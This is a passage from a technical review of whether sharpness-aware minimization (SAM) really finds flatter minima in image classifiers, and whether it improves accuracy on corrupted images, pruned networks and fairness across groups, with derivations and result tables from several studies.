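
The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the average case depends on the mean curvature over all directions. In a large network, the worst case and the average case can differ greatly. Suppose a network has 10 million weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in every other. A movement of length 0.05 in that direction raises the loss by 0.125, while random movements of the same length raise it by about 0.00000001 on average. A training method can therefore lower the worst case and raise the average case at the same time.

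### Confidence alone can make a network look flat

Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness in 2021 as a measure that avoids the rescaling objection. Despite the name, larger values mean a sharper minimum. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version called relative sharpness, which multiplies the squared norm of the last layer's weights by the trace of that layer's Hessian. For the cross-entropy loss, it has an exact formula with a short derivation.

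Let $\phi$ be the features that the earlier layers compute from a picture, and $W$ the last layer's weights, with one row $w_j$ for each class. Leaving out bias terms, the scores are $z=W\phi$. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to a score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbf 1\{j=y\},$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class. The label term is a constant, so it disappears at the second differentiation:

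$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial z_j\,\partial z_l}=p_j\big(\mathbf 1\{j=l\}-p_l\big).$$

The scores are linear in $W$, so each derivative with respect to a row of weights brings in one factor of $\phi$. The block of the Hessian for rows $j$ and $l$ is therefore $p_j(\mathbf 1\{j=l\}-p_l)\,\phi\phi^\top$. The trace uses only the blocks with $j=l$, and the trace of $\phi\phi^\top$ is $\|\phi\|^2$. The result is

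$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\;\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j(1-p_j)\;\|\phi\|^2 .$$

For a whole data set, the last two factors are averaged together over the pictures.

The middle factor measures how uncertain the network's prediction is. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, it is 0.189 when the top class has a probability of 0.9, 0.020 at 0.99 and 0.0002 at 0.9999. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so by this measure a confident wrong answer is as flat as a confident right one.

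The original form of relative flatness behaves in the same way. It sums $\langle w_j,w_l\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{jl})$ over all pairs of rows, and inserting the blocks above gives

$$\|\phi\|^2\Big(\sum_jp_j\|w_j\|^2-\Big\|\sum_jp_jw_j\Big\|^2\Big).$$

The bracket is the variance of the class weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. It also goes to zero as one probability approaches 1.

Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant $\alpha>1$ leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the network more confident. The factor $\|W\|^2$ grows by $\alpha^2$, but the confidence factor eventually shrinks exponentially, so relative sharpness eventually falls. With two classes and a lead of 4 between their scores, doubling the weights divides relative sharpness by 13, and multiplying them by five divides it by more than 300,000. With a lead of only 1, relative sharpness rises at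 first, doubling when the weights double, because the network's confidence is still low. Unlike the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described, this one changes the network's probabilities and preserves only the ranking of the classes.

Walter and colleagues state the result for a very broad class of sharpness measures. Their proof doesn't cover all of it, since their condition even admits a measure that is constant. It does work for any measure that shrinks along with the Hessian, such as the trace or the top eigenvalue. Nor does it help to look at earlier layers. In networks built from linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, the curvature all starts at the loss and passes backwards through the layers, so if it vanishes at the last layer it vanishes everywhere. (Attention layers in transformers can add curvature of their own.)

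Comparing the sharpness of two training methods requires some control for confidence, because one method may simply have pushed the training loss closer to zero.

### The case that SAM flattens

The first evidence came from the papers that introduced SAM and ASAM. Foret and colleagues found lower curvature, measured by the Hessian's eigenvalues, after training with SAM than with SGD. Kwon and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap better than ordinary sharpness did, which was part of their case for ASAM.

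Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) later also controlled for confidence in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and measured its worst-case adaptive sharpness after putting the scores on a common scale. To find the worst disturbance, they applied 20 steps of AutoAttack's improved PGD to the weights instead of the picture. When each weight could move by about 0.3% of its size, sharpness was 0.071 after SGD and 0.048 after SAM. At 0.5%, it was 0.201 and 0.139. Test accuracy was 80.7% with SGD and 83.1% with SAM. Larger scores can't explain the drop in sharpness here, so SAM does seem to flatten the loss in the sense closest to its own objective.

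The timing of SAM's effect also suggests a link between flatness and accuracy. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) started training networks with SGD and switched to SAM at different epochs, keeping the initial weights and batch order the same. For a WideResNet-16-8 on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. After the switch, the top Hessian eigenvalue fell as abruptly as the test error. Networks that used SAM for the first 80% of training and then switched to SGD lost most of the benefit and ended at sharper minima. Zhou and colleagues report the same late-switch effect for ASAM.

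Sharpness and test error therefore change together when training switches to or from SAM. We would expect this if flatness caused the lower error, but also if SAM reduced sharpness and test error separately.

Zhou and colleagues explain the speed of the change with a stability argument. An optimiser can settle at a minimum only if small deviations from it don't grow. Let $h$ be the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian, $B$ the batch size, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $a$ a constant that describes how gradient noise lines up with curvature. An earlier result for SGD limits the sharpness of stable minima to $h\le B/(\gamma^2a)$. For SAM they derive the stricter condition

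$$h\Big(1+\frac{\rho^2a}{B}\,h\Big)\le\frac{B}{\gamma^2a}.$$

If $x$ is $h$ divided by SGD's limit, this condition becomes $x\,(1+x\rho^2/\gamma^2)\le1$. When $\rho$ equals the learning rate, $x$ can be at most 0.62. SGD tends to end close to its own limit, so the minimum it finds is unstable for SAM. After the switch to SAM, the weights leave that minimum exponentially fast but stay in the same valley of the loss, and soon settle at a flatter point. Experiments showed the same sequence, with the training loss jumping after the switch and no loss barrier between the old minimum and the new one.

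The proof needs several simplifications. It uses the squared loss and a version of SAM that does not divide by the length of the gradient, so $\rho$ multiplies the gradient instead of setting the length of the disturbance. It also assumes that SAM computes the disturbance and the update on independent batches. That last assumption is awkward because Li and colleagues found in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that SAM's benefit depends on using the same batch for both. The argument probably captures why SAM leaves sharp minima quickly, but it does not explain why models at flatter minima should classify new pictures better.

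### The opposite result from ten matched seeds

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM often narrows the generalisation gap while making minima sharper. They trained each network under six conditions: plain SGD, weight decay and data augmentation (random crops and flips), each with and without SAM. For each of ten random seeds, all six networks started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. They could therefore compare networks in pairs, using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests corrected for testing several measures. They tested ResNet-18, VGG19 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes).

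In the main experiment, which trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, adding SAM with $\rho=0.05$ to plain SGD cut the generalisation gap from 28.1 to 20.6 points and raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4%. Corruption accuracy also rose. Relative flatness increased from 34.6 to 75.1, the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.032 to 0.107, and average-case sharpness about fourfold. All three measures increased in all ten pairs.

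The result held at other batch sizes and learning rates:

| Batch size, learning rate | Gap, SGD | Gap, SAM | Relative flatness, SGD | Relative flatness, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 0.001 | 28.1 | 20.6 | 34.6 | 75.1 |
| 128, 0.001 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 27.9 | 139.6 |
| 256, 0.01 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 16.6 | 49.0 |
| 128, 0.01 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 70.7 |

In the two SGD columns, flatter networks always have smaller gaps. In every row, however, SAM makes the network sharper and the gap smaller. Mason-Williams and colleagues connect this kind of reversal with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. A study that pools networks from different training settings can find that flatness predicts a small gap even though, within each setting, adding SAM increases sharpness and shrinks the gap.

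They also varied SAM's radius at a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001. Each training accuracy below is the test accuracy plus the generalisation gap.

| $\rho$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SGD) | 100% | 72.0% | 28.1 | 34.6 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 74.2% | 25.8 | 57.9 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 77.4% | 22.6 | 70.2 |
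| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 20.6 | 75.1 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 9.8 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 62.9% | 1.6 | 4,156 |

Test accuracy is highest at $\rho=0.25$, where relative flatness is 140 times the SGD value. At $\rho=0.5$ training collapses, and the generalisation gap is the smallest in the table only because the network also does badly on the training images. A small gap therefore means little without the accuracy. The smallest $\rho$ gives a network that is both flatter and slightly more accurate than the SGD one.

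Results differed on TinyImageNet, where the networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. With a ResNet-18, SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and narrowed the generalisation gap from 49.6 to 46.3 points, while the Fisher–Rao norm fell from 0.479 to 0.427 and average-case sharpness fell by about 4%. Relative flatness could not be computed because it needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte processor has. With a VGG19, SAM raised accuracy from 60.4% to 63.8% without a statistically significant rise in sharpness. The SAM networks' averages were slightly higher than those of the plain networks on both measures, although Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the SAM networks as flatter.

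Greater sharpness didn't guarantee better accuracy either. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG19, SAM raised relative flatness from 8.4 to 67.5 and lowered test accuracy from 57.5% to 56.1%. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, relative flatness rose from 347 to 1,459 and accuracy fell by a point.

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a sharper minimum may simply mean tighter boundaries between classes. They trained small networks to separate two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, every network still classified all the test points correctly, but two measures of sharpness, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, went up. Sharpness is therefore not always a sign of memorisation. The experiment doesn't show that complexity itself makes minima sharp, though. Every network was trained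 for 300 epochs, and one trained on closer circles may end up less confident, which by itself raises relative flatness.

### How far the opposite result goes

The plain networks in the main experiment reached only 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the 95% that ordinary training can reach, because they were trained without augmentation and at a low, constant learning rate. At the higher learning rate, plain SGD reached 83.8% to 85.0%, and SAM's gain shrank from 7.4 points to less than 2. Some of SAM's gain in the main experiment may therefore come from making up for poor training settings. SAM also used about twice the computation, because both methods ran for 100 epochs and each SAM epoch takes about twice as much.

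Near-zero training loss is a more serious problem for the sharpness figures. The plain ResNet-18 ended with an average training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999 on the correct class. In this range, relative flatness is roughly proportional to the training loss if the weights and features stay the same size. A rise in the loss from 0.0001 to 0.0002 would therefore roughly double relative flatness, and SAM's rise from 34.6 to 75.1 is only slightly more than a doubling. The Fisher–Rao norm has the same problem because it depends on the loss gradient, which also vanishes as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1.

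The runs at different radii suggest that this happened at the larger ones. When SAM raised relative flatness to 4,876, the network still misclassified 7% of its training images, so it could hardly have been near-certain about all of them. The sharpest networks in that table had not finished fitting the data. Mason-Williams and colleagues matched training loss in some of their toy problems, but in the image experiments they matched the number of epochs.

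Two of the measures behaved very differently in their experiment with random labels. They gave some or all of the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels, trained networks to fit them, and then measured sharpness with the original labels. With all labels random, the Fisher–Rao norm was 283, against 0.031 for ordinary training, while relative flatness rose only from 33.7 to 47.1. The measures differ because the Fisher–Rao norm depends on the labels, which the formula for relative flatness does not contain. A network that has memorised random labels is confidently wrong about the original ones, so most of the nine-thousandfold rise in the norm probably comes from the change of labels. The rise is therefore poor evidence that complex functions have sharp minima.

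The average-case measure also differs from what SAM minimises. Mason-Williams and colleagues average the absolute change in the loss over 100 perturbed copies of the network, at a distance of only $0.005\rho$. SAM searches for the single worst direction at the full distance $\rho$, 200 times as far. In a network with millions of weights, random directions almost never line up with the few highly curved ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that SAM targets robustness close to the current weights and need not lower every global measure of sharpness.

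More conventional training settings weaken the result further. With augmentation and the higher learning rate, the plain ResNet-18 reaches about 92% on CIFAR-10, and adding SAM then lowers all three measures:

| ResNet-18 with augmentation, learning rate 0.01 | Test accuracy | Average-case sharpness | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 256, SGD | 92.1% | 0.109 | 2.39 | 1,605 |
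| Batch size 256, SAM | 93.1% | 0.023 | 1.17 | 1,173 |
| Batch size 128, SGD | 92.3% | 0.083 | 2.09 | 2,865 |
| Batch size 128, SAM | 93.3% | 0.022 | 1.01 | 2,354 |

The significance tests do not show this because they compare each condition only with plain SGD, so none compares augmentation alone with augmentation plus SAM. For VGG19 under the same settings, SAM lowers average-case sharpness and the Fisher–Rao norm but raises relative flatness.

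The claim that SAM makes minima sharper therefore doesn't hold in general. It holds for several measures when networks train without augmentation until their loss is almost zero. In training closer to normal practice, most of the evidence shows that SAM lowers sharpness, especially sharpness in the worst direction. The result is still important because it shows that one network can generalise better than another and yet be sharper by measures designed to predict generalisation.

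### Better accuracy without flatter minima

The strongest evidence against flatness as the cause comes from applying SAM to a tiny part of the network. Most image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the network's internal signals to a standard range and then apply a trainable multiplier and offset to each channel. These multipliers and offsets usually make up less than 0.1% of the weights. Müller and colleagues perturbed only them in SAM's first step, then updated all the weights as usual. The results for the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 were as follows:

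| Training | Test accuracy | Worst-case adaptive sharpness, radius 0.003 | The same, radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80.7% | 0.071 | 0.201 |
| SAM on all weights | 83.1% | 0.048 | 0.139 |
| SAM on normalisation layers only | 84.2% | 0.090 | 0.296 |

The most accurate network, 3.5 points ahead of the SGD network, is also the sharpest. This comparison uses the same confidence-corrected, worst-case measure by which ordinary SAM flattens the network, so the objections to the matched-seed study don't apply. On most of the other measures Müller and colleagues tried, SAM on the normalisation layers also gave sharper minima than SAM on all weights.

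Disturbing fewer weights is not enough to explain the gain, so something about the normalisation layers matters. Disturbing an equally small set of randomly chosen weights gave 81.0% accuracy, barely above SGD. An existing method that picks weights by estimated importance reached 83.1% with the same number of weights and 83.9% with half of all weights.

The flatness explanation could still hold if only flatness with respect to the normalisation weights matters. SAM on those layers minimises the loss under perturbations of their weights alone, whereas the measurements above perturb every weight. But this claim is much narrower than the one that motivated SAM, and the generalisation bound gives no reason to expect it.

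The advantage of applying SAM only to the normalisation layers, rather than to all weights, varies with the setting. With stronger augmentation the same WideResNet reached 85.4% against 85.3%, which is essentially the same. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, SAM and ASAM on all weights both scored 77.65%, and ASAM on the normalisation layers scored 77.82%. Small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100 gained more, reaching 69.1% against 66.6% for SAM on all weights and 64.4% without SAM. The argument holds even without an advantage over ordinary SAM, as long as SAM on the normalisation layers keeps the gain in accuracy without the reduction in sharpness.

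In the same experiments, leaving the normalisation layers out of the disturbance did little harm to ordinary SAM but markedly lowered the accuracy of ASAM's element-wise version. Müller and colleagues suspect that this version already disturbs mainly the normalisation layers. That is plausible because ASAM scales the disturbance to each weight by the square of the weight's size, and the normalisation multipliers typically start at 1, while most other weights are much smaller. If so, part of ASAM's advantage over SAM may come from which layers it disturbs, and its immunity to rescaling may matter less than Kwon and colleagues supposed. In line with this, Müller and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from variants of SAM that are immune to more kinds of rescaling.

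They also measured the rank of the learned features, roughly the number of independent directions the features use. It fell from 4,004 with SGD to 3,798 with SAM and 3,728 with SAM on only the normalisation layers. Unlike lower sharpness, lower rank goes with higher accuracy in these three cases. But rank doesn't order all the methods by accuracy either, because ASAM on all weights had the lowest rank, 3,613, and was less accurate than ASAM on only the normalisation layers.

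Larger comparisons have also found flatness to be a weak predictor of generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found that sharpness often correlates poorly with generalisation. Müller and colleagues took their sharpness measure from this study, where it had the best correlation with test error on CIFAR. Walter and colleagues summarise the study as showing that sharpness often reflects training settings more than the quality of the result. This fits the SGD networks in the matched-seed study, which became flatter mainly as the learning rate rose.

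Theory gives no general guarantee either. In linear regression with prediction $w^\top x$ and squared loss, the Hessian of the average loss is $\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, which does not depend on $w$. With more weights than training examples, infinitely many values of $w$ fit the data perfectly. All are equally flat by the Hessian and by SAM's measure, but their predictions on new inputs can differ by any amount. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness to Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), Wen, Li and Ma report that, for two-layer ReLU networks in some settings, the flattest networks include ones that generalise badly, yet training methods that minimise sharpness still find ones that generalise well.

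Experiments that intervene on flatness directly also provide evidence in its favour. Han and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, Han's group found in 2025 that preventing relative flatness from falling during training held the network back in the memorising phase. This is better evidence than a correlation, but relative flatness falls as confidence rises, so keeping it high may also stop the network from becoming confident, which could explain the effect on generalisation.

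## Accuracy on corrupted images

SAM gives higher accuracy on corrupted images than SGD in nearly every direct comparison. Most of the gain is about what one would expect from any network with higher accuracy on clean images, and in the best-controlled comparison, higher clean accuracy accounts for all of it.

### Gains by type of corruption

Chen and Zhou tested SAM on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with 19 kinds of corruption, four more than the standard set, at all five severities. Each cell below gives the accuracy with SGD, then with SAM.

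| Network and data | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | 51.1 → 53.7 | 71.9 → 75.9 | 85.2 → 85.2 | 85.9 → 86.5 | 74.8 → 76.6 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10-C | 49.5 → 54.8 | 73.5 → 77.5 | 85.2 → 87.3 | 85.9 → 87.9 | 74.9 → 78.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100-C | 22.4 → 25.6 | 47.5 → 51.1 | 55.4 → 58.8 | 60.0 → 63.3 | 48.1 → 51.5 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100-C | 26.1 → 29.8 | 51.1 → 55.2 | 59.9 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 67.3 | 51.9 → 55.6 |

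The gains on CIFAR-10-C are largest for noise and blur, where the networks made the most errors to begin with. The gains on CIFAR-100-C are nearly the same for all four groups, between 3.2 and 4.1 points.

With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, SAM removes about 14% of the errors on blurred pictures but only 5% of those on noisy ones. In the other three comparisons, SAM removes a smaller share of the errors on noisy pictures than on any other group. Noise is also the hardest kind of corruption, and a SAM-trained ResNet-18 still misclassifies nearly half of the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and three quarters of the noisy CIFAR-100 pictures.

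XSAM, Chen and Zhou's method, adds another 0.1 to 0.8 points overall. They give no error bars for the corruption results, so differences this small are hard to interpret. SAM's overall gains of 1.8 to 3.7 points are less likely to be due to chance, particularly because other groups also report gains.

### Corruption gains beside clean gains

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy on the same networks, in their experiment with ten matched seeds. These are the averages for a ResNet-18:

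| Data and training | Clean accuracy, SGD → SAM | Corruption accuracy, SGD → SAM | Clean gain | Corruption gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 72.0 → 79.4 | 58.6 → 66.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 88.6 → 90.8 | 68.8 → 71.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 53.0 → 55.6 | 38.8 → 41.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, augmentation | 69.7 → 70.5 | 44.6 → 45.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| TinyImageNet, plain | 50.3 → 53.7 | 28.3 → 29.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
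| TinyImageNet, augmentation | 50.8 → 52.0 | 34.5 → 35.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The last two columns show that, in the first row, SAM improved accuracy almost as much on clean images (7.4 points) as on corrupted ones (7.7 points). The network therefore became little more robust, and corruption still lowers its accuracy by about 13 points. The other CIFAR rows are similar. On TinyImageNet without augmentation, SAM increased the drop from about 22 points to 25.

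On TinyImageNet without SAM, augmentation raised clean accuracy by only half a point but corruption accuracy by 6.1 points. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than any of the SAM rows, because the small gain on clean images can't explain the gain on corrupted ones.

### Effective robustness

A one-point gain in clean accuracy often doesn't bring a one-point gain in corruption accuracy, though comparing the two gains directly assumes that it normally does. A network with 96% clean accuracy can gain at most 4 points on clean images but about 25 on corrupted ones, so a small clean gain may go with a much larger corruption gain even under ordinary training.

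Effective robustness corrects for this. Let $A(f)$ be the clean accuracy of a network $f$ and $A_C(f)$ its corruption accuracy. Researchers first fit a curve $\beta$ to a collection of ordinary networks, so that $\beta(a)$ is the corruption accuracy to expect at clean accuracy $a$. Effective robustness is the distance from that curve:

$$E(f)=A_C(f)-\beta\big(A(f)\big).$$

If a method moves networks along the curve relating clean accuracy to accuracy on corrupted images, they do better on corrupted images because they are better classifiers overall. A method adds robustness in this sense only if it lifts networks above that curve.

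Aizawa and Hayashi (2025), in *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, provide data for a rough version of this test. They trained three networks with SGD and with SAM, using three seeds and standard augmentation, and evaluated each trained network on both clean and corrupted images. A straight line through the SGD results for the three networks serves as $\beta$. Its slope is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.06 on CIFAR-100, so an extra point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 normally comes with more than two points of corruption accuracy.

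| Network and data | Clean gain from SAM | Corruption gain from SAM | SAM's corruption accuracy, predicted | SAM's corruption accuracy, measured | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 0.1 |
| WideResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 0.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 77.7 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 0.4 |
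| WideResNet-28-2, CIFAR-100 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 47.4 | 46.8 | −0.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 0.2 |

SAM's accuracy gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is two to three times its gain on clean images. This is almost exactly what the line relating clean to corrupted accuracy predicts, so the larger gain does not indicate extra robustness. Effective robustness averages about zero over all six networks, and most of the individual values are no larger than the variation between seeds.

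Three networks are very few for fitting a line, and they differ in size as well as accuracy, so this check on the claim of added robustness can't rule out a small effect. The gain in corruption accuracy is consistent, however. Aizawa and Hayashi also trained the networks with five curricula, schemes that decide which pictures to use at each stage of training. SAM had higher average corruption accuracy than SGD in all 36 comparisons, including those without a curriculum.

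Early in training, their own curriculum leaves out the images whose loss changes most under a one-step FGSM attack. Its best version raised the SAM-trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 49.9% to 51.0% on CIFAR-100-C and from 79.0% to 79.9% on clean images, so the two gains are again nearly equal.

In Chen and Zhou's results, more of the gain on corrupted images could reflect real robustness. SAM raised the clean accuracy of their ResNet-18 by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, and their DenseNet-121 gained 0.6 and 2.0 points. Applying the slopes from Aizawa and Hayashi's networks to these clean gains gives predicted gains of 1.0 to 2.5 points on corrupted images. The measured gains were 0.8 to 1.8 points larger than predicted.

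This surplus is worth following up, but it depends on slopes from networks trained with different augmentation and from a test with fewer kinds of corruption. Chen and Zhou also don't say whether the clean and corrupted figures come from the same training runs. If the clean average differed by 0.3 points, the CIFAR-10 prediction would change by 0.7 points. For now, SAM looks to have little or no effective robustness on CIFAR.

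### A set of much lower figures

Zhang and colleagues report the main result that points the other way. In their test on CIFAR-10-C, SAM did worse than SGD and adversarial training did far worse than both:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 34.9% |
| Adam, another standard optimiser | 93.9% | 29.6% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| ASAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.4% | 36.7% |
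| ESAM, a cheaper variant of SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.2% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 84.5% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 89.2% | 23.1% |

These numbers are about 40 points below comparable results. Aizawa and Hayashi's ResNet-18 reached 74.1% on CIFAR-10-C with SGD, and Chen and Zhou's reached 74.8%. Mason-Williams and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 scored 58.6%, even though it classified only 72% of clean images correctly.

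The reduced test set, which has 1,000 examples and nine kinds of corruption at the middle severity, doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy at the middle severity should be fairly close to the average over all five severities. Random sampling adds an error of about 1.5 points to a single accuracy near 35%, far less than the difference of about 40 points. The choice of corruptions doesn't explain it either. The test includes snow, frost, fog and brightness, and SGD averages 40.7% on these four, whereas Chen and Zhou's SGD network averages 85.2% on weather corruptions.

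The results for adversarial training are even stranger. The $\ell_\infty$ network classifies 84.5% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy is between 11.6% and 18.2% on each of the nine corruptions, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Even on images that are only brightened, its accuracy is 16.1%. A difference in how the corrupted and training images were prepared could explain such uniform failures, but this is only a guess.

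Zhang and colleagues' table also can't support the conclusion that SAM protects against corruption better than adversarial training does. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, by Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, found that adversarial training does improve corruption accuracy when its perturbation radius is well chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested corruption only at 8/255 and 128/255, the usual radii for resisting attacks. They also trained a network at 1/255, which lost just 0.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they don't report its corruption accuracy.

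It is weak evidence against SAM for the same reasons. SAM's average (32.0% to 33.9%) is below SGD's at all four radii tested, and at $\rho=0.3$ SAM is less accurate than SGD on every kind of corruption. This consistent pattern would matter if the absolute numbers were credible. ASAM's four-point lead over SAM has the same weakness, and it is also harder to interpret because equal radii do not produce equal perturbations in the two methods. Until someone reproduces these figures with the full benchmark, the other three studies deserve much more weight.

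The benchmark's name can also mislead. In *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024), "CIFAR10-C" may mean CIFAR-10 with wrong labels in the training set. Learning from wrong labels is a different problem from classifying corrupted images, so the paper's definition needs checking before its figures are included in a comparison like this one.

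### Larger images

The best-known result at ImageNet scale comes from Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2022), who used SAM to train vision transformers from scratch. These networks split an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. SAM improved their accuracy on both clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C, and it helped them more than it helped convolutional networks.

The 2022 experiments used neither large-scale pre-training nor strong augmentation. Transformers usually do poorly under these conditions, which leaves a better training method a lot of room to help. In experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, adding augmentation reduced SAM's gain in accuracy on corrupted images from 7.7 points to 2.7 for CIFAR-10, and from 3.1 to 0.8 for CIFAR-100. The 2022 result may therefore overstate how much SAM would help a network trained with a strong modern recipe.

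Evidence from smaller versions of ImageNet is less encouraging. On TinyImageNet, SAM raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than a point, with or without augmentation. The standard errors on those averages are about 0.9 points, much larger than on CIFAR. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) used ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. Its unpruned ResNet-50, trained with ASAM, scored 82.9% on clean images and 44.6% on corrupted ones. Accuracy therefore still fell by nearly 40 points under corruption, but there is no SGD network for comparison to show how much ASAM helped.

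### Pruned networks

Ueno and colleagues mainly studied pruning, which deletes most of a network's weights to make it smaller and faster. Pruning tends to reduce accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones. On ImageNet-100, deleting 90% of the weights with an existing method, Hessian-Aware Pruning, lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on clean images and 5.2 points on corrupted ones.

They argue that part of the problem is SAM's fixed radius. Suppose a network starts with $d$ weights and pruning deletes a fraction $s$ of them, leaving $m=(1-s)d$. Leaving aside ASAM's scaling by weight size, a disturbance of length $\rho$ in a random direction changes each surviving weight by about $\rho\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$ on average. The total change is therefore about $\rho\sqrt{2m/\pi}$. Divided by the original number of weights, it falls in proportion to $\sqrt{1-s}$ as pruning proceeds. Their method,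 SA-SAM, cancels the fall by enlarging the radius:

$$\rho(s)=\frac{\rho_0}{\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

The radius is 2.2 times as large at 80% sparsity and 3.2 times as large at 90%.

The argument depends on counting deleted weights as weights that move by zero. If we average over only the surviving weights, a fixed radius already makes the typical movement larger as the network shrinks, by a factor of 3.2 at 90% sparsity. SA-SAM raises that factor to 10. The derivation doesn't show which average matters for robustness, so only the method's results can justify it.

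At first sight those are very good. Ueno and colleagues combined SA-SAM with a new rule for choosing which weights to delete, which multiplies a weight's size by an estimate of how sensitive the loss is to it. Corruption accuracy at 90% sparsity was as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning, ASAM | 78.2% | 53.4% | 44.6% |
| SA-SAM and the new rule | 77.7% | 51.2% | 43.2% |
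| Hessian-Aware Pruning, ASAM | 75.9% | 47.2% | 39.4% |
| AdaSAP, an earlier pruning method built on ASAM | 67.7% | 37.7% | 31.3% |

But most of the improvement comes from the new deletion rule. On ImageNet-100-C at 90% sparsity, the rule gave 42.9% accuracy with ordinary ASAM, 3.5 points above Hessian-Aware Pruning. Switching to SA-SAM added 0.3 points. Ueno and colleagues made the same switch with four deletion rules at two levels of sparsity. Corruption accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.8 points in seven of the eight cases and fell by 0.5 points in the other. Every change was smaller than the standard deviation of the ASAM runs. The enlarged radius may help a little, but the results are too noisy to show that it does.

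AdaSAP's poor scores show that ASAM can do little to make up for a bad choice of which weights to prune. We can't tell from the study whether sharpness-aware training helps pruned networks at all, because it doesn't include a comparison with the same pruning under SGD.

### Uneven effects across groups

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. In *FairSAM*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on clean face photographs and chest X-rays, then tested them on corrupted versions. They measured how many points accuracy fell under corruption for each of two groups. The difference between the two drops, which they call corrupted degradation disparity, is zero when corruption reduces accuracy equally for both groups.

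FairSAM changes the weight of each training picture. Both groups get the same total weight however many pictures they have, and within a group, the pictures whose loss rises most when the weights move count for more. It still computes one disturbance for each batch, as SAM does. The disparities, in percentage points, were:

| Task, groups and corruption | Ordinary training | SAM | FairSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
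| CelebA faces: large nose, by age, snow | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
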